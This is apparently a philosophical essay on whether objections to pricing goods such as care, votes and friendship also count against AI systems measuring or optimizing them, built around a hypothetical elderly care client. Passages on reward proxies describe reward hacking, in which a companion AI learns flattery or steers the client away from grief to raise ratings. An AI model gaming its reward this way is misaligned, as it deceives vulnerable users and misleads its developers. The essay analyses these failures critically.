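# Should AI Be Barred from Measuring and Optimizing Some Human Goods?

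## Pricing, measuring and optimizing: what the question means

Commodification means treating something as a thing to buy and sell. Philosophers have long argued about whether it damages some goods, such as friendship, votes or the care of old people, even when buyer and seller are both content. AI systems can now assign numbers to things that few people used to measure, such as the warmth of a conversation, and engineers can train the systems to maximize those numbers. The question is whether any good objections to pricing certain goods are also reasons to forbid AI systems from measuring them, or to forbid engineers from training systems to maximize the measurements.

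In a hypothetical case, a home-care agency sends a carer for half an hour every morning to Edith, who is 84 and lives alone. After one visit, the agency's app stores three numbers: 31 minutes in the house, five of the six listed tasks completed, and a satisfaction score of 4 out of 5, which Edith gives by tapping one of a row of faces. The carer didn't change the bed because Edith had started to cry about her sister. The carer sat down with her instead, but the app has no field for recording that.

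Measurement here means assigning numbers or grades to something by a fixed rule. Philosophers have reached little consensus on a definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, but this one is broad enough to cover all three of the app's entries. The entries carry different amounts of information. Thirty minutes is twice as long as fifteen. Five tasks is an exact count, though it treats opening the curtains and giving an insulin injection as one task each. The satisfaction score may give only an order. The encyclopedia uses the example of rating agreement from 1 to 7, where there is no reason at the outset to think that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. A monthly average satisfaction score of 4.2, the figure a manager would want, therefore rests on the unchecked assumption that the steps are equal.

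### Five acts

The agency can do at least five things with Edith's mornings, and complaints about "quantifying care" tend to treat them as one. It can describe a visit, as the carer does by noting that Edith was low and talked about her sister. It can score the visit. It can price the visit, say at a fixed fee per half hour. It can make the score a target for people, with a bonus for carers who average above 4.5. And it can have engineers train an AI system to maximize the score.

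Turning a description into a score involves choices about value. *We Should Not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* points out that, for concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as well-being, whoever chooses the definition and the indicators also decides which moral values, and whose, the scale reflects. The agency's designers may never have thought they were making a moral decision when they chose to count a made bed but not a conversation.

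Scoring and pricing can each happen without the other. The agency could charge a flat fee and never grade a visit, and Edith's daughter could record her mother's good days in a private diary and score them out of ten, with no money involved. An argument against pricing therefore needs further support before it applies to scoring.

A score is also different from a target. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) observes that the owner of a Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps, could use it purely for data. But the device presents its count as an evaluation, which tempts people to adopt the count as their goal. The agency's manager could likewise use the satisfaction scores as data, to learn that one carer's clients are all unhappy, or make them a target by basing carers' pay on them.

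Training an AI system on the score goes further than setting a target for staff. A carer can still give up a bonus to sit with Edith, because the bonus leaves the carer's other reasons for acting intact. A training procedure adjusts the system only to raise the score, whatever the system learned in earlier training.

Lawmakers could intervene at different points in this sequence. They could ban measuring, which would forbid anyone to collect or compute a given score, or ban only optimizing, which would allow the score but forbid using it as a target or as a reward in training.

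### Rewards and proxies

Reward is the number that engineers train an AI system to increase. Suppose a supplier sells the agency a voice companion that talks with Edith between visits, and wants it to comfort her. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first estimates an objective from data and then optimizes it (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). To estimate the objective, engineers have people read pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer, then fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. The reward model can then assign a reward to any reply, including ones no person has rated.

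The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training then proceeds. The companion produces replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the companion to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty discourages large departures from the companion's starting version. This cycle repeats many times.

In a made-up example of one adjustment, Edith tells the companion she slept badly. A candidate reply asking what kept her awake scores 1.1, and one telling her how brave she is scores 1.8. The procedure then makes the companion slightly more likely to call people brave, without checking whether Edith wanted to talk about her sister.

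The reward here is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a value that is hard to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, writes r* for the objective that developers actually want and r̃ for the reward they use. Training does not optimize r* directly because nobody can observe it, so developers build r̃ from human labels, labels by other AI systems, or automatic checks. A chess program rewarded for winning is an exception because it pursues the goal itself, and a program that searches for computer-checkable proofs comes close, but a reward for comfort is a proxy.

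*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the reward model is the only measure of quality inside the training process. The reward can therefore keep rising while the quality that people care about falls, and the engineers will not see the difference until they run a separate test.

Proxies are common, and people mostly adopt them for decent reasons. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth cites test scores for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research, and grants that proxies let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure. Neth also separates several ways a proxy can differ from the value behind it, and Edith's record could illustrate all of them. Time and completed tasks are what Neth calls a subset proxy, because they are parts of good care but leave out other parts. The tapped face is arguably a correlated proxy, because it tends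 to accompany good care without being part of it. If the agency adds its numbers into one index with equal weights, the index could cover the right features and still balance them wrongly.

Proxy optimization means changing behaviour or the world to raise a proxy as far as possible. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its reward in ways that fail to serve the value behind it. In an often-repeated example from 2016, retold in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its cameras. Similarly, Edith's companion might learn to steer her away from her sister shortly before the row of faces appears. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports the shared finding of this research that the gap between a proxy and the value behind it widens with optimization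 pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends.

### Goodhart's law

Economists met the same problem earlier, with banks and borrowers in place of the robot. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target some measure of the money supply, usually one that had moved in step with national income. Once they targeted it, the relationship often broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart noted this in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies as the first reference to what became "Goodhart's law". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original wording, which says that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes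 a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*.

Goodhart has since applied the idea to machine learning. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a case where statisticians build a predictor from honest data and the people being judged then alter their own data, at a known cost.

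Taken literally, Strathern's sentence is too strong. A hospital that sets a target for hand-washing may well get cleaner hands. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes efforts to distinguish cases where optimizing a proxy serves the intended goal from cases where it harms the goal, which is partly a mathematical question. Goodhart's law has a more basic limitation as a guide to what to ban, because it applies to the money supply and infection counts as much as to comfort. So it cannot, by itself, explain why care or love should have a protection that inflation statistics lack.

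### Three meanings of "this should not be measured"

Someone who objects to the agency measuring Edith's care could mean that nobody can measure it well. They could mean that measuring it does harm, for example by making carers focus on completing checklists. Or they could mean that measuring it is wrong even if the number is accurate and nobody is worse off.

People easily confuse these claims. In Justice Everywhere's *Can Grading Love & Care be an Injustice?*, the philosopher Lisa Herzog imagined an app that scores family members from 0 to 100 on how well they care for elderly relatives. Herzog suspected that the measuring would change the good itself, so that relatives with a claim to love and care would instead receive acts calculated to raise their wellbeing.

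Readers who replied questioned the key steps of this argument. One asked what would be left of the objection if a device could measure care precisely. Tom Parr asked whether the complaint was about measurement as such or only about proxies that track the wrong thing. Herzog conceded that the argument needed an extra premise about accuracy, namely that with love and care we would end up measuring proxies. Another reader asked whether the app would replace love or merely supplement it. Herzog saw no major problem with a supplement and said the crux was crowding out, the weakening of an existing motive or norm when a price, reward or measure arrives. This is a claim about harm, and experiments can test it. Herzog was left with an intuition, which Herzog found hard to pin down, about whether a person's attention is on the grandmother or on the score.

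Joseph Raz's argument, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, is a sharper version of the thought that accuracy and harmlessness are beside the point. Suppose a stranger offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Raz thinks part of the indignation you would feel comes from what comparing companionship with money symbolizes. In his view the two are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common scale on which to trade them off. Only someone who believes this can have companionship, so a more accurate exchange rate would not help. Ruth Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person happens to take part in.

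Raz's case also differs from Edith's because his offer trades companionship for money, while a companionship score that is only recorded in a diary involves no trade. To extend the argument from prices to measurements, one has to show that scoring companionship is offensive even when no exchange is being considered.

Of the three claims, the one about accuracy cannot support a principled ban. It may justify withdrawing a bad score today, but the limit would shift whenever the sensors improved. The claim about harm can support a ban if the measuring itself causes the harm. If one particular use causes it, the natural remedy is to forbid that use. Herzog's example is apps that let drivers bid for parking spaces, which measure willingness to pay and so favour the rich. Herzog objects there to the use of the measurements rather than to the measuring itself. The claim that measuring is wrong in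 itself would support a ban most directly, if anyone can defend it.

Either way, anyone proposing a principled limit has to specify which goods it covers and why. In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, Debra Satz agrees that markets shape culture and can undermine valuable relationships, but thinks that worries about corruption offer "little guidance about where and when to use markets" outside a few cases, such as friendship, where a sale destroys the good. The same objection would apply to a ban on scoring "human" things.

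There are four positions on this question. The first, corruption by pricing, is that putting a price on a good can degrade it by valuing it in a lower way than it deserves. Sandel (1998) made this argument prominent in *What Money Can't Buy*. The second, corruption by measuring, applies the worry to numbers instead of prices. Nguyen calls the problem value capture, in which a simplified outside measure displaces people's own richer values and comes to dominate their reasoning. The third is that no good is off limits in principle. *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, by Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, argues that the meaning of a sale is a social convention and that a culture should revise conventions that do it too much harm. The fourth, which Satz represents, sets limits by power and vulnerability. On this view, we should ask whether Edith could refuse her score, and who gains power over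 her or her carer by having it.

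## The argument that some goods are corrupted by being priced

The idea that some things are above price is much older than the modern dispute over kidney sales and commercial surrogacy. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguished things that have a price, which can be replaced by an equivalent, from things that have dignity, which cannot. For Kant, skill and hard work have a market price because they serve general human needs. Wit and a lively imagination have an affective price because people enjoy them without needing them. Keeping promises and acting kindly from principle have dignity. Human beings have it too, because they are capable of morality.

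The contrast depends on whether a thing has an equivalent, not on how much it is worth. A painting insured for £50 million still only has a price, because its owner could use the money to buy another painting of the same value. A family compensated for a death has not received an equivalent, however large the sum.

Kant adds that bringing dignity into "computation or comparison" with price attacks its holiness, which goes further than saying that nobody should sell it. But he gives dignity only to persons and the moral quality of their will, which leaves out prizes, votes and most of what people value in a friend. He also counts labour among the things that have a price, so a follower of Kant could pay Edith's carer by the half hour, provided nobody treated the carer merely as a means. Philosophers who wanted to keep friendship or honours off the market needed more than Kant's two categories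 of price and dignity.

### Why a fair bargain may not be enough

In his 1998 lectures, Sandel separates two objections to selling things. The first, which he later calls the fairness objection, is about coercion. A peasant who sells a kidney to feed a starving family has agreed to the sale, but poverty left little choice. This objection concerns the conditions of the sale, so it would not apply in a society where nobody was desperate. The second objection is about corruption. If selling a kidney degrades the human body, it degrades a rich seller's body as much as a poor one's, so redistributing wealth would not answer the objection.

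Sandel (2013) tries to isolate the corruption objection with the example of queues for hearings at the United States Congress. Committees give some seats to whoever arrives first. Lobbyists who don't want to wait pay companies to hire people, some of them homeless, to stand in line. One company charges $50 an hour. To set aside the complaint that ordinary citizens can't afford this, Sandel imagines the government taxing the lobbyists and spending the money on vouchers, so that anyone could hire a line-stander. He thinks selling the seats would still be wrong, because it treats Congress as a business when it is supposed to be an institution open to all citizens equally.

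A sceptic could answer that vouchers would only reduce the inequality, and that any remaining discomfort is about whatever inequality is left. The example persuades only people who still object after imagining the unfairness completely gone. Sandel thinks they object because the sale applies "a lower mode of valuation" than Congress deserves. He takes the idea of higher and lower modes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson.

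### Anderson on ways of valuing

Anderson argues in *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* that markets should be more strictly limited because there is more than one way to value things. People use a kettle, respect a colleague, admire a pianist and love a child, and these attitudes differ in kind rather than in amount. Parents who valued their child only as an extremely useful possession would be making a mistake, and valuing the child more highly in that way would not correct it.

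Markets are well suited to things we use. Pomona College's *Anderson’s criticism of markets*, a course handout, lists the norms that Anderson thinks govern market goods, and buying a kettle illustrates all of them. The trade is impersonal, since buyer and shopkeeper can be strangers who owe each other nothing afterwards. It is egoistic, because each may look after their own interests. The benefit is exclusive to the buyer. The shop is "want-regarding", which means it responds to what customers want without asking whether they need it or have good reasons. Unhappy customers rely on "exit", going to another shop, instead of "voice", arguing about how this one is run.

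These norms suit a shop that sells kettles better than they suit a friendship. Friends owe each other things, and part of what they enjoy exists only because they enjoy it together. A good friend sometimes refuses you what you want, and when something goes wrong, you would normally argue it out before looking for a new friend. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 28 Chapter Summary*, a guide to one of Anderson's essays, describes a similar argument against paid sex. In Anderson's view, paid sex replaces a gift that two people make of themselves with something impersonal and lopsided.

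Anderson objects to market norms, which don't have to govern every exchange of money. *Moral limits of what exactly* lists three alternatives to the market that Anderson discusses: the internal standards of professions, the exchange of gifts, and public goods. Doctors, for example, earn salaries but follow medical standards. According to the Pomona handout, the danger arises when profit-making employers press them to follow market norms instead, by giving unnecessary procedures to patients who can pay and inferior care to patients who can't. By the same reasoning, Edith's carer doesn't turn care into a commodity just by being paid.

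### Walzer and Radin

The political theorist Michael Walzer defends similar limits on different grounds in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argues that each social good has its own principle of distribution, based on what the good means to the people who share it. Medical care should go to those who need it, and public office to those who qualify. Injustice arises when people who have plenty of one good can convert it into all the others. A society therefore needs "blocked exchanges", things that money may not buy. Walzer's list includes political power, criminal justice, prizes and honours, love and friendship, and exemption from military service.

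The American Civil War draft of 1863 is an example of the last of these. Sandel recounts that a conscript could hire a substitute, and that Congress later set a flat fee of $300 for exemption, about a year's wages for a labourer. Walzer objects that the rich could buy their way out of a duty that all citizens shared. This objection has force even for people who don't think soldiering is sacred.

Walzer's list also includes "desperate exchanges", bargains that people accept only because they have no tolerable alternative. *From Babyselling to Boilerplate*, by the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin, includes these among the kinds of commodification that critics consider wrongful. But they fall under Sandel's fairness objection, whereas love and friendship are on the list for a different reason. So even a list of unsaleable things that everybody accepts doesn't establish that selling them is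 wrong because it corrupts them.

In *Market-Inalienability*, Radin (1987) focuses on the people who do the pricing. She distinguishes fungible property, which money can replace, from personal property, which has become bound up with who someone is. A wedding ring is fungible in a jeweller's tray but personal on a widow's finger, and paying her its price would not compensate for the harm of taking it. Radin argues against "universal commodifiers", who hold that anything with a willing seller and buyer should in principle be for sale.

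Radin thinks that even describing such goods in market terms can do harm. A 1998 review of her book *Contested Commodities* called it a treatise on "market rhetoric, not markets", because its target is economists' habit of analysing sex, family life and political commitment as if they were trades. She worries that people who learn to describe their bodies and relationships as assets will come to see themselves as asset managers. In a passage that Harvard's *Legal Theory* quotes, Radin summarises the strongest form of the argument, which holds that the market makes each person, and keeps each person, a "self-aggrandizing profit- and preference-maximizer". Her own position is milder and allows some goods to be partly commodified.

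The economist Kenneth Arrow objects in his review, *Invaluable Goods*, that the effect of talk on behaviour is not empirically clear, and that the law is not obviously better than individuals at deciding which goods are too personal to sell. The first objection seems right as a demand for evidence. If Radin could provide that evidence, her claim would apply more widely than Sandel's, since it requires only that people habitually describe goods in market terms, not that they sell them.

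### The argument in steps

Put together, these writers supply the materials for a single argument:

1. People properly value different things in different ways, such as using, respecting, loving and admiring them, and these ways differ in kind.
2. For some goods, the proper way is one of the higher ones, and merely using them falls short.
3. To sell something as a commodity is to treat it as a thing for use, which its owner may swap for anything of equal price.
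4. Selling one of these goods therefore treats it in a lower way than is proper, and this can destroy the good, degrade it, or erode the motives that sustain it.
5. Making the bargain fair does not change how the sale treats the good.
6. So there is a moral reason against selling these goods, even when buyer and seller are equals and both consent.

The first step is to deny that all goods can be translated into a single unit of value without loss. Sandel thinks every corruption argument shares this denial. He doubts that anyone can prove or refute it in general, so he illustrates it with a story. In the 1970s, St Anne's, then a women's college at Oxford, debated whether students could have men to stay overnight. The older dons objected on moral grounds but were embarrassed to say so, and argued instead that male guests would use hot water and wear out the mattresses. The college compromised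 by charging each guest fifty pence a night. The next day's headline in the *Guardian* was "St. Anne's Girls: Fifty Pence a Night". The charge covered the hot water but didn't address the dons' moral objection. The story doesn't prove that goods are incommensurable, but it does show that restating an objection as a cost can change what the objection is about.

Critics mostly attack the third step. Brennan and Jaworski hold that the meaning of a sale is a convention, and Satz, in Boston Review, observes that a religious person can buy a bible without thinking its price expresses its worth. A defender could make the weaker claim that sales tend to encourage a lower way of valuing. That is more plausible, but it replaces a claim about what selling means with a prediction about what sellers and buyers will come to think.

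Sandel also limits his conclusion by treating what the law should forbid as a separate question, because a ban can do more harm than the wrong it prevents.

### Destroying, degrading and eroding

The fourth step covers three different kinds of damage, which need different support.

Selling a good can destroy it. In a 2012 essay for Boston Review, Sandel points out that you can hire someone to collect your post or listen to your troubles, but you can't buy a friend, because the payment dissolves the friendship or turns it into something else. Likewise, if the committee auctioned a Nobel Prize, the prize would no longer be the honour the bidder wanted. These claims rest mainly on what friendship and prizes are, so they don't need experimental support. They also give lawmakers little to do, because nobody needs to forbid a purchase that can't be made, though there may be a case for punishing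 sellers who pretend it can.

A sale can degrade a good without destroying it. A best man can buy a wedding toast online, at $149 for a custom speech or $19.95 for a standard one. Sandel expects that most couples who were moved to tears by such a toast would value it less if they later found out where it came from. Bought honours work similarly. A university that quietly sells a few places to donors' children can keep its prestige, as long as outsiders can't tell who paid.

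Both examples depend on concealment, whereas a bought kidney filters blood just as well when everyone knows its price. This suggests a partial test, in which researchers tell some recipients that a toast was bought, don't tell others, and compare how much each group treasures it. The results would show whether people value bought toasts less, but not whether they are right to, which is the question that the word "degrade" raises.

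The dispute over presents involves the same gap. The economist Joel Waldfogel calculates that holiday giving destroys about 20 percent of the value of what people spend, because givers choose worse than recipients would, and concludes that cash is usually better. He treats the reluctance to give cash as a stigma and doesn't ask whether it might be justified. Gregory Mankiw explains the reluctance in his economics textbook by arguing that choosing a good present takes effort and so signals love. Sandel replies that if love were private information, a bigger cheque would send a stronger signal. This reply overlooks Mankiw's point about effort, which a cheque doesn't show. Sandel argues more convincingly that attentive giving is part of loving someone, as well as evidence of it. Whether he is right is a judgement about love, to which Waldfogel's estimate is irrelevant.

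Finally, selling a good can erode the motives that sustain it. The sociologist Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying for blood drives out people who would have given it for free. Arrow asked why a market should reduce anyone's altruism, when those who want to give can still do so. Sandel answered in the 2013 article that where blood is routinely sold, giving it away may come to seem foolish, or even like taking income from a poor person who could have sold theirs. Experiments on whether payment crowds out other motives can test this prediction about behaviour.

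The exchange reflects a disagreement about whether generosity runs out. In 1954 the economist Dennis Robertson suggested that economists help to conserve the scarce resource of love, and Lawrence Summers told a Harvard congregation in 2003 that "we all have only so much altruism in us". If they are right, buying blood saves generosity for families and friends. Sandel thinks virtues grow with exercise, as muscles do. He objects that nobody has proved the scarcity view empirically, but he supports his own view by citing Aristotle and Rousseau, who also offered no empirical evidence.

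In Boston Review's *Keeping Markets in Their Place*, a reply to critics, Sandel accepts the economist Samuel Bowles's point that whether markets corrode virtues is partly an empirical question. Even if experiments clearly showed that they do, someone would still have to decide whether those virtues are worth protecting when doing so reduces efficiency.

### A clear case: votes

Almost nobody defends an open market in votes. Satz (2023) notes that such a market would raise ethical concerns even if buyers and sellers were well informed, equally powerful and better off for the trade, so unfairness between them can't be the whole problem. Sandel explains the problem using what he calls the republican conception of citizenship, in which being free means sharing in self-rule. A citizen uses a vote properly by judging what would be good for everyone. Someone who sells it treats a share in public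 judgement as private property, as described in the third and fourth steps.

Sandel then asks why it is disreputable to sell a vote to a party boss for $500 but respectable to cast one for the sake of a $500 tax cut. He considers and rejects three answers. The tax cut comes from public funds, but that seems worse than a bribe from private ones. The politician might break the promise, but it would be odd if unreliability made the offer more honourable. The promise is open to everyone, but then an open market in votes should be fine too. Sandel concludes that if democracy only adds up people's interests, there is no good reason to ban the sale of votes.

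There are at least two objections to this. First, a tax cut is a policy that the whole electorate will live under, and opponents can argue against it on its merits, which they can't do with a cash bribe. Second, a sold vote helps decide who governs people who had no part in the deal. That harm to third parties would justify a ban even for someone who sees voting as a way of adding up interests. Because other arguments also support banning the sale of votes, our confidence that votes should not be for sale is weaker evidence for the corruption argument than it first appears.

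### A disputed case: surrogacy

In commercial surrogacy, a couple pays a woman to bear a child and give it up at birth. At the time of Sandel's lectures, the surrogate typically received $10,000 plus medical expenses and the broker $15,000. In the best-known American dispute, the "Baby M" case, the surrogate, Mary Beth Whitehead, changed her mind and fled to Florida with the baby. A lower court upheld the contract, but in 1988 the New Jersey Supreme Court struck it down as the sale of a child, or at least of a mother's right to her child. It gave custody to the father and visiting rights to Whitehead.

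The fairness objection here is that a woman can't know how strongly she will bond with a child she has not yet carried. The couple's lawyers replied that Whitehead already had children. Sandel answers that bearing a child to keep doesn't teach a woman what it is like to bear one and give it up.

Anderson's objection would apply even to a surrogate who knew exactly what to expect. The contract requires her to repress any love she feels for the child, and so diverts her labour from the emotional bond that pregnancy "rightly" promotes. Sandel compares commercial surrogacy with the black market run by Thomas Hicks, a country doctor in Georgia who sold some 200 babies between 1951 and 1965. Hicks found homes for children whose mothers were already pregnant, whereas a surrogacy business pays women to become pregnant in order to give the child up. Sandel finds the legal industry more objectionable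 in that respect.

Anderson's whole argument depends on the word "rightly". Someone who thinks that a woman may carry a child as a service to another family, and that the bond that matters is the one the new parents will form, will reject the second step and so have no reason to accept the fourth. Evidence that surrogates often grieve would strengthen the case against enforcing their contracts by showing harm or poor information, but it would not settle what pregnancy is for.

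### Disagreement about what a good is for

The most serious difficulty for the argument, which Sandel states himself, is explaining what determines the proper way to value a good. If a society's current customs determine it, the argument can't be used to criticise those customs, and the objection to selling something disappears once people get used to selling it. If the good's essential nature determines it, the argument's defenders have to show that practices have fixed natures.

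Wells (2014), in *Review of Michael Sandel's What money can't buy*, argues that Sandel mistakes unease about new practices for evidence of corruption. Politicians have long paid people to write their speeches and hardly anyone minds, so the unease about bought wedding toasts may also wear off. Many people in the nineteenth century found life insurance morally troubling, yet Sandel objects only to its newer uses. Wells also warns that customs can protect injustice. People once defended the family as a realm of love that commerce should not enter, which helped to shield domestic tyranny from criticism. Feminists campaigned for women's right to sell their labour partly to break that tyranny. Claims that a change would "corrupt" a traditional practice have often served to keep people in their place, and Wells compares them with the claim that gay marriage corrupts marriage.

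Sandel answers the charge that his argument rests on mere convention by saying that intuitions are only its starting point. People who accept sperm-selling but reject baby-selling may have to revise one of those views when they compare the two. The method can therefore criticise custom, though it doesn't guarantee that people who use it will agree.

Sandel's main reply is that no one can avoid the disagreement by talking about fairness instead. In *Keeping Markets in Their Place* he points out that people also disagree about what fairness and equality require, and the 2013 article argues that policies which look neutral already rest on judgements about value. The economist Alvin Roth helped design exchanges in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors without payment. Someone who thinks that moving organs between bodies violates the body's integrity should oppose these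 swaps as well as sales. Someone who objects only to treating the body as spare parts for profit can accept the swaps and reject the sales. Someone who thinks that we own our bodies should allow both. Any rule about kidneys will suit some of these views better than others, so he wants citizens to argue about them openly.

The kidney example shows that a rule can't be equally welcome to everyone, but it doesn't quite show that a legislator must decide which view of the body is true. A liberal could permit sales without taking a position, on the ground that adults should settle such questions for themselves. Sandel would say that this puts freedom of choice above the other values at stake, which is also a moral judgement. He is right, but people with opposing views of the body could share that judgement.

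People still have to decide what to do when the public argument ends without agreement. Ignatieff complains in *The Price of Everything* that once everyone has had their say, it is unclear what policy Sandel wants them to support. Sandel does suggest one possible policy for surrogacy, which is to leave it legal but tell courts not to enforce the contracts. A surrogate who changed her mind could then keep the child, and nobody would go to prison for having paid her.

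## Whether the argument carries over from prices to measurements

No one buys or sells anything when Edith taps a face on the app, so the corruption argument counts against her satisfaction score only if it still works when "sold" is replaced with "measured" or "maximized by an AI system".

Some of the argument's premises need no change. The claims that people properly value different things in different ways, and that merely using some goods is an inadequate way to value them, are about the goods, not selling. The claim that selling such goods treats them wrongly even when the bargain is fair has a plausible counterpart. If scoring Edith's mornings treats them wrongly, it does so even when the score is accurate and she has agreed to it. The premise that selling something treats it as exchangeable for anything of equal price is harder to carry over, because it is much less obvious that scoring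 something treats it as exchangeable.

### What prices and scores share

| | Price | Recorded score | Reward in AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts different things on one scale | Yes | Yes, within what it covers | Yes |
| Leaves out context | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lets one thing replace another | Yes, for anyone with the money | Only if someone chooses by the score | Yes, whenever the rewards are equal |
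| Offers something for sale | Yes | No | No |
| Leads to a transfer of ownership | Usually | No | No |
| Excludes people who can't pay | Yes | No | No |

A common scale usually leaves out context. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, and a hide was the amount of land that would support an average family. It was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground, and only local people could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can add acres up, but the total doesn't show how many families the land will feed. A fixed fee for half an hour of care and a score of 4 out of 5 leave out the same sort of detail.

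Some objections to prices do not apply to scores. Walzer's complaint that the rich convert money into every other good has no direct counterpart, because nobody can spend a satisfaction score. Scores can exclude people in other ways, as when a university discards every application below a grade cut-off, but that objection is to how the university uses the grades.

Whether scores make things interchangeable depends on how people use the scores. Edith's daughter can write "7" in her diary for two different days without thinking the days are interchangeable. So the premise about swapping fails for scores that people only record.

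The argument works better against training. Engineers often build a reward by adding up several scores, each multiplied by a weight. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) points out that this treats values as "mutually compensatory", so that enough of one makes up for a loss of another. Suppose the supplier of Edith's voice companion gives comfort and honesty equal weights of 0.5. A flattering reply that scores 10 for comfort and 2 for honesty gets a total of 6. A franker reply that scores 6 and 5 gets 5.5, so training favours the flattery. The weights set an exchange rate between comfort and honesty, even though no money is involved.

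Weighted sums can also rule out a compromise that many people would choose, a limitation the same paper describes mathematically. Suppose the companion could behave in three ways: all comfort, scoring 10 for comfort and 0 for honesty; all honesty, scoring 0 and 10; or a mixture, scoring 4 and 4. Neither extreme beats the mixture on both counts, and many people would choose the mixture. But no weights that add up to 1 will select it, because the mixture always earns 4 and one of the extremes always earns at least 5.

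Engineers can avoid both results by setting a minimum for honesty instead of a weight. With a minimum of 3, the mixture is the best option. The premise about swapping is therefore an objection to one common way of building a reward, but it would not justify a ban on optimizing comfort under constraints.

### Value capture

A recorded score could still do damage by changing how people think, which is Nguyen's concern. On Nguyen's definition, value capture happens when three conditions hold:

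1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. They are in a setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit version of some value, typically a simplified, standardized or numerical one.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

Nguyen describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who tracked their steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were behind on their daily step counts. Nguyen doubts the friends ever consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

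The main example comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, in which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder study the law school rankings published by *US News & World Report*. Before the rankings, some American law schools concentrated on research, some on corporate law, and some on serving their local community. Applicants read about the schools, visited them and talked to people, and in doing so often had to work out what they wanted from a legal career. The ranking depends mostly on the grades and test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates. A school that put its effort into anything else fell in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave up their distinctive missions.

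Nguyen distinguishes what happened to the schools from what happened to the students. A dean who chases the rankings to keep a school open is responding to bad incentives and may still believe in the school's old mission. According to Espeland and Sauder, most students seemed to care about the rankings directly, which Nguyen counts as value capture. Value capture is harder to establish than the change in the schools. Employers also look at rankings, so an applicant who cared only about getting a job could easily sound like one who cared about the rankings themselves.

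The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a cleaner case. Its makers warned in a long accompanying report that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that governments largely ignored the report and became very invested in their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. They may have cared about their rank for the sake of national prestige.

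Nguyen doubts that institutions can solve this problem by finding better measures, because what makes a measure good for an institution makes it bad as a personal value. A large organization has to pass information between people who share little background, so it needs measures that mean the same thing everywhere and that different staff apply in the same way. Written comments on an essay can address a future nurse and a future lawyer differently, but an admissions officer can't sort ten thousand comments the way they can sort grades. Nguyen cites historical work by Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, who found that American schools standardized grades largely for the convenience of administrators and employers. A well-meaning charity also needs standardized measures, even if nobody in it wants control over anyone.

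Taking part in choosing the measure helps only a little. In a slightly fictionalized example from Nguyen's own university, humanities staff defending their departments agreed on targets of 5 percent more posts and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would have liked to include creativity, but the group had no way to track it over the years. Nguyen calls this value swamping. The values are the group's own, but they no longer include whatever can't be coordinated on at a large scale.

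Nguyen attributes these losses partly to institutions' current methods, which AI may change. A language model could read every carer's notes and report that several clients had recently lost a relative, without anyone scoring a visit. That would relieve some of the pressure to turn care into numbers. Training a system to maximize comfort would restore that pressure, because training needs a numerical reward.

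### Using a proxy without being captured

Someone can use a proxy such as a step count without being captured by it, if they keep judging it against the richer value they care about. Nguyen imagines wanting to feel less stiff and clumsy after too much time at a laptop, and choosing a daily step target because "feeling good in my body" is hard to act on in a busy week. A few months later, Nguyen asks whether the steps have helped, and keeps, changes or drops the target. Likewise, an applicant who wants to work on immigration reform can consider a school's rank, because rank brings influence, and still choose a lower-ranked school that teaches activism better.

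People can easily lose control without noticing. Academics may sincerely say they care about truth while judging every article by its citation count. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the metric has replaced only the standard they use in practice. A survey of their values would not detect it.

Nguyen thinks this is harmful because values need to be tailored to the person who holds them. As a new rock climber, Nguyen tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. Nguyen enjoyed climbing again when the goal became doing elegant climbs as delicately as possible. Someone captured by the difficulty scale would have treated the misery as a reason to train harder.

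Consent doesn't remove this harm, since a value someone adopts willingly can still fit them badly. Nguyen's argument resembles Sandel's in that respect, but the two object to different things. Sandel objects that selling a good treats it in too low a way, whereas Nguyen objects that people end up with values that suit them poorly. Nguyen's objection is therefore about consequences, and it gives no reason to object to a score that nobody has internalized.

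It also applies awkwardly to AI systems themselves, because a companion trained only to raise a comfort score arguably had no richer values for the score to displace. The people whose values are at risk are Edith, her carer, the agency's managers and the engineers. Like the person with the step counter, the engineers can stop, ask whether the reward still serves Edith, and change it.

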